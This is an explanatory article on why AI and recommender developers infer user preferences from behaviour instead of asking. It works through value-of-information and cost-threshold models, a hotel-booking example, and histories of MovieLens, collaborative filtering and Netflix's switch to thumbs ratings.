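# Economic incentives for AI developers to infer user preferences instead of asking

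## Two ways to find out what users want

Companies that build AI products learn what their users want in two ways. In explicit elicitation, a company asks the user and records the answer, for instance through a rating, a survey or a clarifying question. In passive inference, a company estimates what the user wants from behaviour or conversation that the user produced for another purpose. Passive inference uses behavioural signals, which are recorded actions that serve as evidence of a preference, such as a click, the time someone spends on a video, a copied answer or a rephrased request. Social media feeds, travel sites and AI assistants all use both methods. One economic explanation for the mixture is that watching users costs developers much less than asking them, so developers watch, and their products end up serving wants that users would not stand by if they thought about it.

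Much of the research literature calls these two methods explicit and implicit feedback. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) distinguishes them by the person's purpose. People give explicit feedback when they use a button or form meant for it, knowing that the system will treat their input as a judgement. They give implicit feedback while doing a task of their own, and may not know that a system is drawing conclusions from what they do.

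Suppose a woman tells an assistant to book her a hotel in New York for Saturday night, for no more than $250. Some of the hotels that qualify are quiet but a long walk from the sights, and others are central but noisy. The assistant can ask which she prefers. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, built an experiment around questions of this kind, including one about a New York hotel, and gave each answer option a benefit and a drawback so that people could see what they were giving up. Instead of asking, the assistant can look through her last six city trips, find that she stayed in the centre on five of them, and book a central hotel.

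A user's history can supply some of the details missing from a request, but not others. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents that operate a phone on someone's behalf handle this. A user who says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" has left out the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. The agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations, but it has to ask how many people are coming. The researchers wrote 130 such tasks around one fictional user with 3,051 recorded past events, and a language model played the user and answered questions. Even the best of the seven models they tested, Claude Opus 5, asked for only about 44% of the details that the history could not supply. When the researchers added a separate step for clarification, agents could finish more tasks correctly, but more of their questions were unnecessary. The test counts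 unnecessary questions, but because the user is simulated, it doesn't measure how much they would annoy a real person.

### Stated, revealed and endorsed preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want, assuming they choose what they prefer. An endorsed preference is what they would stand by after informed reflection.

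All three can differ for the woman going to New York. When the assistant asks whether she wants a quiet hotel or a central one, she says quiet, but her past bookings are for central hotels. She chose those hotels because the booking site listed them first, and she said "quiet" because the assistant gave her only two options and she had slept badly the night before. She is making the trip to see her sister in Queens. If she thought about that and looked at a map, she would want a hotel within walking distance of her sister's flat, even with some traffic noise. The assistant didn't offer that option, and her booking history doesn't show it.

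Philosophers and economists have drawn similar distinctions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes an AI system that does what a person's behaviour reveals they prefer from one that does what the person would want if they were rational and informed. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with "normative" ones, which represent a person's actual interests. That is a stricter standard than endorsement, since a mountaineer can know all the facts, think hard about the danger, and still endorse a climb that is bad for them.

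Endorsement also depends on when somebody checks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when looking back on it with their later preferences, so their answer on Sunday morning may differ from their answer a year later. People can also disapprove of their current tastes, as in Ashton and Franklin's (2022) example of someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't.

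The endorsed preference may also not exist yet. The woman had no view about hotels in Queens until she looked at the map. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on older psychological research to argue that people in a new situation usually form their preferences by reflecting, rather than already having them. If so, a quick question can miss an endorsed preference as easily as a click log can.

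### How recommender systems rank and how chatbots learn

A recommender system is software that selects items for a user and puts them in order. The social network X has published much of the code for its own, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version fills a user's main timeline. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will engage with each one. Filters, which run both before and after the ranking, remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last stage mixes in advertisements. For the ranking step in a 2026 release of the code, the trade publication PPC Land lists fifteen actions that the model predicts, among them liking, replying, lingering on a post and blocking its author. The system multiplies the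 predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(\text{post}) = \sum_{k} w_k \cdot P(\text{user takes action } k \mid \text{user, post})$$

The probabilities are estimates about the user, but the company chooses the weights. Bekavac and Mayer cite figures from the time of X's 2023 release in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. That weight reflects the company's judgment of what a reply is worth, and a user who replies to a post because it made them angry pushes similar posts up the ranking.

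Hotel sites work in a similar way. According to Booking.com's *How we work* (2025), a property needs many clicks, many bookings and few cancellations to appear near the top of the default list. The site combines this with what the user typed into the search form and with the user's own past searches and reservations, unless they have opted out of personalised recommendations. It also compares customers. If one person often books Paris, Barcelona and Rome, and another books those three plus Berlin and Madrid, the system may suggest Berlin and Madrid to the first. The commission that a hotel pays can also affect its position. This does not fit well with the standard account of recommender systems, in which they estimate what users prefer and serve them accordingly. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes that account as dominant in the literature and disputes that it justifies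 the systems.

Chatbot developers start from explicit elicitation, though usually not from the eventual user. Human annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer and gives each a numerical score. Finally the developer trains the chatbot itself to produce answers that score highly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual equation. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $r$ as the score,

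$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' picks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the reward model as a way to save money by needing less human feedback. A developer pays for a limited number of comparisons and can then use the model to score any answer. When a chatbot with no information about the woman recommends a central hotel, the recommendation may partly reflect what annotators liked rather than anything about her.

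Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that recommender systems and reward models share the economic assumption that people tend to choose what they value most, with some random error. In the common formula, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options and the error term at its standard setting, this reduces to the reward model's equation. The formula allows for random error but not for a consistent bias away from what the person values, such as a tendency to choose whichever hotel is listed first.

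### Where the line blurs

Tapping a thumbs-up button is a deliberate judgement that takes the user almost no effort, and researchers disagree about whether it is explicit or implicit feedback. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) classes likes and thumbs-up as explicit, while Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, count liking as implicit. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020), in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, instead place ways of asking on a scale of effort and information, with likes and star ratings at the low end and full conversations at the high end. Because the effort of answering varies so widely, an argument about the effort a ten-question survey takes may not apply to a single tap.

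Users also complicate inference by changing their behaviour to influence the system. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some deliberately skipped videos of a kind they normally enjoyed because their feeds had become repetitive and they hoped to be shown something different. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback. In the company's logs, such a skip looks the same as one made out of boredom. Thirty-four interviews are too few to establish how common the habit is, but they show that users sometimes make requests through their behaviour.

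Users can state preferences and reveal them indirectly in the same conversation. A user may say they prefer certain hotel chains, then pick the second of three options, then mention a bad back. Designers have to decide which of these to treat as a preference. *MAESTRO* (2026) instructs a booking agent to store what the user freely says they want, but to ignore a pick from a short list the agent offered, since the user may only be trying to move on. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) instead instructs the model to assume that a value the user often chose in the past is their preference. If a user picked central hotels from short lists five times, an agent following *MAESTRO*'s rule would store nothing, while one following the other rule would record a preference for city centres.

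Human travel agents deliberately mix asking and inferring. Those in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) asked clients to describe memorable moments from earlier trips and inferred from the stories what would suit them, especially when a client did not know the destination. In borderline cases like this, the person's purpose is still the best guide. Evidence counts as explicit elicitation if the person gave it to tell someone what they want, and as passive inference if they produced it while doing something else.

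### The claim in three parts

The economic argument bundles together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One argument for inferring preferences is that asking users costs a company more than observing them. Asking takes users' time and attention, drives some of them away, and requires spending on design and compliance. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) supports this argument for search engines. It reports that explicit feedback is rare because it interrupts people, while implicit feedback comes in far larger quantities at much lower cost. But this compares the cost per signal, and signals vary in quality. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection* notes that a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift. If an assistant needs dozens of past bookings to guess what one question would have settled, the bookings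 are cheap only because the company already had them. A fair comparison would use the cost of getting the decision right, which also depends on how much an answer would change the decision.

The explanation claim is that this difference in cost accounts for what companies do. But a company might also record behaviour because advertisers pay for the results, or because behaviour predicts better. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested the second possibility with 267 people who chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of their later ones, against 71% for an agent that saw only the written instructions. Two observed choices were enough to match the instructions. The gap was small, and it closed when an AI system wrote the instructions,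 so the difficulty was mostly in putting preferences into words. Still, it gives a developer a reason to prefer behaviour even if asking were free. The agents in *iPrefBench* failed to ask even when a user was available to answer, so some failures to ask seem to reflect the models' shortcomings more than a decision about cost. The explanation claim therefore needs evidence about companies' decisions, especially what they do when asking becomes cheaper.

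The divergence claim is that the result differs from what users endorse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues in general terms that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect their values. Showing that this happens in a given product requires a separate measure of what people endorse. Ellis and Huang's experiment has no such measure, because it scores both agents against people's later choices, which are also revealed preferences.

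Asking does not guarantee endorsement either. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 90 people answered two clarifying questions before the assistant made its recommendations, and another 90 got recommendations straight away. Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted ones that failed to meet a requirement in their brief.

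## What a question costs and when asking is worth it

The burden of answering questions is easiest to study on a site where answering is voluntary, because people who find it too much trouble answer fewer questions. One such site is MovieLens, a free film recommendation site that asks users to rate films they have seen and uses the ratings to suggest others.

Harper, Li and colleagues (2005), in *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System*, modelled how many films a MovieLens user would choose to rate. They wrote the user's overall benefit from the site as

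$$\pi = \gamma\,Q(x, X) + f(x) + h - c(x)$$

Here $x$ is the number of films the user has rated and $X$ is the number of ratings from everyone else. $Q$ is the quality of the recommendations, and $\gamma$ is how much the user cares about that quality. The user also gets enjoyment from rating, $f(x)$, and from the rest of the site, $h$. The last term, $c(x)$, is the cost of the time spent rating.

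To solve the model, Harper and colleagues assumed that every rating brings the same enjoyment $f$ and the same cost $c$. They also assumed that MovieLens already had so many ratings that a few more from other people would make no difference to this user. Quality then grows as $x^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so each rating helps less than the one before. People with unusual tastes have a higher $\beta$. A user keeps rating until the benefit of one more rating, $\beta\gamma x^{\beta-1}$, equals its net cost, $c - f$. This gives the optimal number of ratings:

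$$x^* = \left(\frac{\beta\gamma}{c-f}\right)^{1/(1-\beta)}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 2. The user rates $10^2 = 100$ films if the net cost of a rating is 0.1, but only $5^2 = 25$ if it doubles to 0.2. The site loses three quarters of this user's ratings, and the quality of the user's recommendations falls by half, from 10 to 5. The site can reverse the loss by making rating quicker, as Netflix tried to do when it simplified its rating scale, or by making it more fun. If rating is at least as enjoyable as it is tedious, the formula no longer applies, because the user has no reason to stop.

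Harper and colleagues compared the model with survey answers and site records from 357 users. The model explained 34% of the variation in how much people rated. Users who enjoyed rating rated more, and those who found it more burdensome rated less. The benefit from better recommendations had no statistically significant effect, although 92% of users named recommendations among their top three reasons for using the site.

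That last result is weak evidence that users don't care about the benefit. The survey asked people to put a money value on it, but many left the question blank or wrote zero, so the researchers had to estimate the value from other answers. Their measure of enjoyment is also flawed, because it counted how often people held rating sessions, which would rise with the number of ratings whatever people's reasons for rating. The researchers warned that the respondents were heavy users. The survey invited only people who had already rated at least 30 films, and the median respondent had rated 556, so anyone who hated rating films had probably stopped long before the survey.

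### Interruption, answering and waiting

Rating a film takes a few seconds, and nothing else depends on it. A question from an AI agent in the middle of a task can be more of a burden. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, count the interruption, the time the person spends answering and the delay to the task separately. If an agent asks a question, then finds the answer in old emails and withdraws the question before anyone replies, it has caused an interruption but taken no answering time. An agent with other work to do loses little by waiting for a reply, so it can be better off asking early.

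The agent's alternative in this model is to search past records, and each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the answer, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

If both probabilities are 50%, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. Since each search also takes time and computing power, the agent should eventually give up and ask.

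The burden of a question also depends on what else the person has to answer. Someone who supervises several agents can answer only one at a time, so each question may delay the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each agent's task separately can be optimal. They designed a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and tested it on 864 simulated sets of tasks. On average, it cut total costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

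### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The basic rule for deciding when to ask long predates today's AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

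Call that probability $p$. Write $u(A,G)$ for the value of acting when the user has the goal, and $u(A,\neg G)$ for the value of acting when they don't. The expected value of acting is

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

The expected value of doing nothing has the same form, with $\neg A$ in place of $A$. Each is a straight line when plotted against $p$, and the lines cross at

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

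The numerator is the harm done by acting when the user didn't want it. The second bracket in the denominator is the benefit of acting when they did. An unwanted calendar window does more harm if the user is concentrating on something else, so $p^*$ rises and the program should be more certain before it acts.

Asking adds a third line, which is usually lower than acting when the user wants the service and higher when they don't. Horvitz therefore replaces the single threshold with one between doing nothing and asking, and a higher one between asking and acting. Suppose opening the calendar when the user wants it scores 1, and so does leaving them alone when they don't. Opening it when they don't want it scores 0, failing to open it when they do scores 0.2, and asking scores 0.8 either way. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 25%, ask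 if it is between 25% and 80%, and act if it is higher. The program came with default values, but users could change them or set the thresholds directly.

These thresholds are an application of the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning the answer to a question before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for AI agents. The agent starts with a belief $b$ about what the user wants, and $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action it could take on that belief. For each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$, it works out its new belief $b_y$ and the value of the best action it could then take. It averages over the answers and subtracts the value of acting now:

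$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

An agent asks only if the expected value of the answer is greater than the cost of the question. If no answer would change what the agent does, the question is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is. For example, there is no point in asking a traveller whether they prefer a quiet hotel if the only rooms left are in the noisy part of town.

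Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities in four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis scored ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the same amount of doubt justified more questions in diagnosis. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a set level, which the researchers had to retune for each task and cost. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) explains why such a level doesn't carry over. A fixed probability threshold is guaranteed to be optimal only if the benefit of acting rises with the probability and the action's other features stay the same. An assistant that is 90% sure should probably still ask before making a non-refundable booking, but not before playing a song.

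People follow a rough version of the same rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people scenarios in which they were told to do something, such as fetch a pot from a cabinet or break down a door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated their likelihood of asking for clarification about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when the instruction had two possible meanings instead of one. A third possible meaning made no further difference, and higher stakes added only about 4 points. In another experiment, participants had to answer questions such as "What drinks do you have?" without knowing what kind of drink the customer wanted. They asked the customer more often when the menu was long, and tended to list everything when it was short.

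### The user's threshold and the company's

Once someone has told an assistant to book a hotel, doing nothing is no longer a sensible option. The assistant must either guess which one they would like or ask. Suppose a right guess is worth 1 to the user and a wrong guess 0.2. Asking first is worth 0.9, because it leads to the right hotel but the question costs 0.1. If the assistant's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing is worth

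$$p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.8p$$

This is more than 0.9 only when $p$ is above 87.5%. Calculating the value of information gives the same threshold. Learning the user's preference improves the outcome by $0.8(1-p)$ on average, which is more than the 0.1 lost by asking whenever $p$ is below 87.5%.

The company that makes the assistant may value these outcomes differently. If it bears only half the loss from a wrong guess, because the user has to sleep in the hotel, a wrong guess is worth 0.6 to the company instead of 0.2. Guessing is then better for the company when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. If the company also loses 0.2 by asking instead of 0.1, because some users abandon the booking when they see a question, that threshold falls to 50%.

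| Whose costs count | Value of a wrong guess | Value of asking | Guess when confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | 0.2 | 0.9 | 87.5% |
| The company's, bearing half the loss | 0.6 | 0.9 | 75% |
| The company's, with costlier questions too | 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% |

The woman going to New York had stayed in the city centre on five of her last six trips. If the assistant infers an 83% chance that she wants a central hotel, she would like it to ask, but a company with a 75% threshold would have it book without asking. She loses little, since guessing is worth 0.87 to her and asking 0.9. But if the company's threshold is 50% and there are only two kinds of hotel, it never has a reason to ask, because the likelier of two options is right at least half the time. If her history pointed equally to both, guessing would be worth only 0.6 to her.

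This gap between the two thresholds is the incentive to infer instead of asking. In general, if a wrong guess costs the user $L$, the company bears a share $s$ of that loss, and asking costs the company $k$, its threshold is

$$p_{\text{company}} = 1 - \frac{k}{sL}$$

The company's threshold equals the user's when it bears the same share of both costs. In the example, a company that bore half the loss from mistakes and half the user's cost of asking, or 0.05, would also have a threshold of 87.5%. A high cost of asking therefore makes a company guess too often only if the company bears a larger share of that cost than of the cost of mistakes. If users put up with questions and the company bears none of the cost of their time, its cost of asking might be only 0.02. Its threshold would then be 95%, and it would ask more often than users want.

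Unreliable answers make asking less attractive to everyone. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves that a question is worth asking when its cost plus the error rate of the answers is below the error rate without asking, where a mistake has a cost of 1. On that scale the hotel question costs 0.125. If 5% of answers were wrong, perhaps because people misread the options, the user's threshold would fall to 82.5%, and the woman would do slightly better if the assistant relied on her booking history instead of asking.

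Whether to ask also depends on the stakes. Suppose a bad recommendation in a video feed leaves the viewer only 0.01 worse off, and the system is 70% sure of its choice. A perfect answer would then be worth 0.003, far less than the 0.1 lost by asking. Neither the viewer nor the company would want a question before every video. A question makes sense only if its answer stays useful for at least 34 videos, so a developer could reasonably ask about broad tastes once and infer the rest.

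### When refunds or competition would close the gap

The contracts for consumer AI products put much of the loss from a wrong guess on the user. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, require users to check the output and accept that they rely on it at their own risk. The company doesn't refund payments unless the law requires it, and it caps its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Despite these legal limits, the company still bears some of the loss, because a disappointed user may cancel a subscription or use more computing power by trying again.

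The way users pay can add to the problem. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue that charging by the token, a small unit of text, rewards wordy output, while a flat subscription rewards providers for saving effort even if quality suffers. They recommend paying for results, such as a fixed sum for each successful hire made by an AI recruiting system. Their argument is about the effort and computing power a provider puts into a task, but it also applies to questions.

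In the hotel example, the company bears 0.4 of the 0.8 loss from a wrong guess. If it also had to refund the user 0.4 for each mistake, it would bear the whole loss. Its threshold would then return to 87.5% if asking cost it 0.1, but rise only to 75% if asking cost it 0.2. To reach 87.5% in the second case, it would have to refund 1.2 for each wrong guess, more than a right guess is worth to the user. An ordinary refund therefore restores the 87.5% threshold only if asking costs the company no more than it costs the user.

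Someone also has to establish that the guess was wrong. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a provider secretly uses a cheaper model and the customer can't easily tell from the responses. The proposed contracts start with a cheap quality check and pay for a more expensive one only when it is likely to be worthwhile. In an experiment that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, such a contract left the customer 14% better off than the best simpler one. But the experiment had reference answers to check the responses against, whereas only the traveller knows whether they really wanted the quiet hotel, and a refund gives them a reason to say they did.

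Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen don't expect the market to produce payment by results automatically. If a few providers dominate and charge near-monopoly prices, only customers with enough bargaining power will be able to get it. If providers compete mainly on performance, charging for computing power may remain the norm. They say payment by results could also spread because customers like it, and note that Amazon already recommends it to organisations.

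Competition could close the gap without refunds if users noticed bad guesses and switched to a company that asks. But the woman sees the hotel she got, not the one she would have got if the assistant had asked. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case, in which a user's own AI agent compares offers from several platforms and each platform can exaggerate how well its offer fits. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, one possible equilibrium is that every platform claims a perfect fit. The agent then learns nothing from the claims and may as well choose at random.

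Keeping a record helps, but the agent learns only about platforms whose offers the user accepted. The number of choices needed to guarantee that users benefit therefore grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose 20 platforms all claim a perfect fit, but the user's original platform is really worth 0.5, one other is worth 1, and the remaining 18 are worth nothing. Over the first ten choices, the user would get at most 0.15 on average, compared with 0.5 for staying with the original platform. In the researchers' test with Amazon data, credibility records corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed on one platform. Competition is more likely to discipline an assistant that orders someone's groceries every week than one that books a holiday once a year.

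### An assistant that calculates whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that makes this trade-off before each response. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, a language model proposes five things the user might mean, scores how well each fits the conversation, and drafts five clarifying questions. For each question, REVOIR simulates the answers that a user with each meaning would give, updates the scores, and estimates how good its final response would be. It asks the best question only if the expected quality of that response, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than if it responded immediately. Where users can correct a wrong response, REVOIR also counts what it would learn from the correction.

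For these factual questions, the researchers measured cost in words. In one setting, the assistant can use up to 100 words in a message and the user up to 50 without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, and at twice the limit it cancels out the value of a perfect answer. The researchers assume that most of the cost falls on the user and that the computing cost is marginal, so REVOIR estimates something close to the user's threshold. A company could find its own threshold by running the same calculation with the cost of lost customers in place of the user's time.

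One of the ambiguous questions was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The answer depends on whether the user means the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. With a small Llama model and the most generous word limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation and scored 0.55 out of 1 for correctness, against 0.49 for answering immediately. A version that asked whatever would most reduce its uncertainty needed 9.1 questions to score 0.54. When the simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions, received 1.3 corrections and scored slightly higher, at 0.56. If a mistake is easy to fix, guessing first can be better for the user as well as for the company.

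In the second test, assistants did cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Some of this advantage came from inference, because REVOIR had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied 50% to 52%, roughly the same as always asking, with one-eleventh as many questions.

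All the users in these tests were simulated. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people review a sample of the factual conversations, they agreed with the simulated user about whether the answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But people accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, so real users may need to make fewer corrections than the tests suggest. The scoring also favoured long answers. When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered without asking anything, it often covered every meaning at once, for example by listing the actors from each version of the film. With some reasoning switched on, it beat all the methods that asked questions. Covering every meaning saves the user from answering a question but gives them more to read, and it wouldn't work for an assistant that has to book one hotel.

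Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions in the factual test. When the researchers let them reason for longer, they generally asked even fewer, and their answers didn't consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra reasoning to try to improve their answers without considering whether they needed more information. The phone agents in *iPrefBench* also asked too few questions.

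## How recommender systems moved from ratings to behaviour

For more than thirty years, developers of recommender systems have been choosing between asking users what they like and inferring it. In the early 1990s, researchers at Xerox built Tapestry, a program that let colleagues comment on emails and news articles. Others could then filter their messages by those comments, for example to see only what a trusted colleague had recommended. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) call Tapestry the first recommender system and credit its developers with the term "collaborative filtering", which means using some people's past choices or ratings to predict what others will like.

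GroupLens followed in 1994. Readers of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, rated articles from 1 to 5, and the system predicted each reader's ratings from the ratings of people who had agreed with that reader before. Academic research relied on explicit ratings for years. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018) describe how the field developed around applications in which users rated items.

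Researchers soon found that readers' behaviour revealed some of the same information as their ratings, without anyone having to ask. Morita and Shinoda (1994) had a small group of people read and rate newsgroup articles, and found that they spent longer on the ones they rated as interesting. Konstan and colleagues (1997), who ran a public trial of GroupLens, reported that predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as those based on ratings, and that reading time supplied far more data. A slightly less accurate signal that covers every article can produce better recommendations than a more accurate one that covers only a few, so GroupLens had a reason to use reading time that was unrelated to advertising.

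### A guess and a confidence weight

Hu and colleagues were building a recommender for a digital television service and could not ask viewers for ratings. They described ratings as the most convenient input because of their high quality. They said developers turn to behaviour when users are reluctant to rate things or a system cannot collect ratings.

Viewing records are harder to interpret than ratings because they contain no dislikes. Someone who didn't watch a programme may have disliked it, never heard of it or been out that evening. How often someone watches something also doesn't necessarily show how much they like it. A person may watch their favourite film once and a fairly good series every week.

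The researchers dealt with this by splitting each viewing record into two numbers. Let $r$ be the number of times a viewer watched a programme, so that $r$ is 2 for someone who watched it twice and 0.7 for someone who watched 70% of it. The first number, $p$, is a guess about whether the viewer likes the programme. It is 1 if they watched any of it and 0 if they didn't. The second is the confidence in that guess:

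$$c = 1 + \alpha r$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly confidence grows with viewing, and Hu and colleagues got good results with $\alpha = 40$. Suppose a model predicts a score of 0.8 for each of three programmes, where 1 means the viewer likes the programme and 0 means they don't. The penalty for each error is the squared difference between the guess and the prediction, multiplied by the confidence.

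| Programme | Viewing $r$ | Guess $p$ | Confidence $1 + 40r$ | Prediction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery series, watched three times | 3 | 1 | 121 | 0.8 | 4.84 |
| Film, 70% watched | 0.7 | 1 | 29 | 0.8 | 1.16 |
| Documentary, never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

If every guess counted equally, the documentary would have a penalty of 0.64 and the other two only 0.04 each. The model would mainly learn to lower its score for the documentary, even though the viewer may not know it exists. With the confidence weights, the largest penalty comes from the cookery series, and the model can keep a high score for the documentary with only a small penalty. The system can then recommend the documentary because it has a high score and the viewer hasn't seen it.

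To make its predictions, the model gives each viewer $u$ a list of numbers $x_u$ and each programme $i$ a list $y_i$ of the same length, typically between 20 and 200. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as $x_u^{\top} y_i$. Training looks for the lists that minimise

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

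The first part adds up the penalties for every pair of viewer and programme, including programmes that nobody in the household watched. The second part penalises large numbers to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. The computer holds the programmes' numbers fixed while it solves for the viewers', then does the reverse, and repeats both steps about ten times. Researchers now call the method weighted matrix factorisation.

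Television data needed further corrections. Some video recorders had logged hundreds of viewings of one programme, so Hu and colleagues made confidence grow with the logarithm of $r$. They also halved the weight of the third programme after a viewer last changed channel and almost ignored the fifth, because by then the viewer might be asleep.

The training data were four weeks of records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, and the test data were the following week's records, excluding programmes that a household had already watched. The model ranked all the programmes for each household, and those the household went on to watch were on average 8.4% of the way down the list, compared with 16.5% for a list ordered by popularity and 50% for a random one. The confidence weights accounted for part of the improvement. When the model used 100 numbers to represent each household and each programme,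 the average position was 8.6% with the weights and 10.5% without them.

The test measured how well the model predicted viewing, but Hu and colleagues acknowledged that a recommender is supposed to lead people to things they would not otherwise have found. They didn't see how to measure that without detailed user studies and surveys. The television service could use their system without asking viewers what they liked, but the researchers would still have had to ask viewers to find out whether it worked.

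### Netflix replaces stars with thumbs

Netflix began by sending DVDs through the post. It knew which discs its customers rented but not whether they watched them, so star ratings were its main evidence of what people enjoyed. In 2006 it offered $1 million to anyone who could predict those ratings 10% more accurately, and Koren and Volinsky were on the team that won in 2009. By then Netflix had also started streaming, which let it record what people played and when they stopped. This made it much cheaper to observe customers, although asking them for ratings was no more expensive than before.

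In March 2017, Variety reported that Netflix was about to replace its five stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. The company had tested thumbs on hundreds of thousands of members in 2016 and received three times as many ratings as with stars. Harper and colleagues' model of the effort of rating would predict this increase, because a thumb is quicker to choose than a number of stars.

Netflix's own explanation, in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, was that stars had confused people. On shopping and review sites, star ratings contribute to a public average, and many members didn't realise that Netflix used them to personalise their own suggestions. They understood that thumbs taught the system their tastes. Because the test made rating both easier and clearer in purpose, the 200% figure can't show how much of the increase came from each change.

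Netflix reduced the role of ratings even though it was collecting more of them. Todd Yellin, its vice president of product, told reporters that Netflix had at one point held more than 10 billion star ratings, and that over half of members had rated more than 50 titles. But members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, then watch the silly films more often. Yellin said that Netflix had made the change because "the implicit signal of your behavior" mattered more. The new percentage shown beside each title, which estimated how well it matched the member's taste, came solely from algorithms that analysed the member's viewing habits and behaviour.

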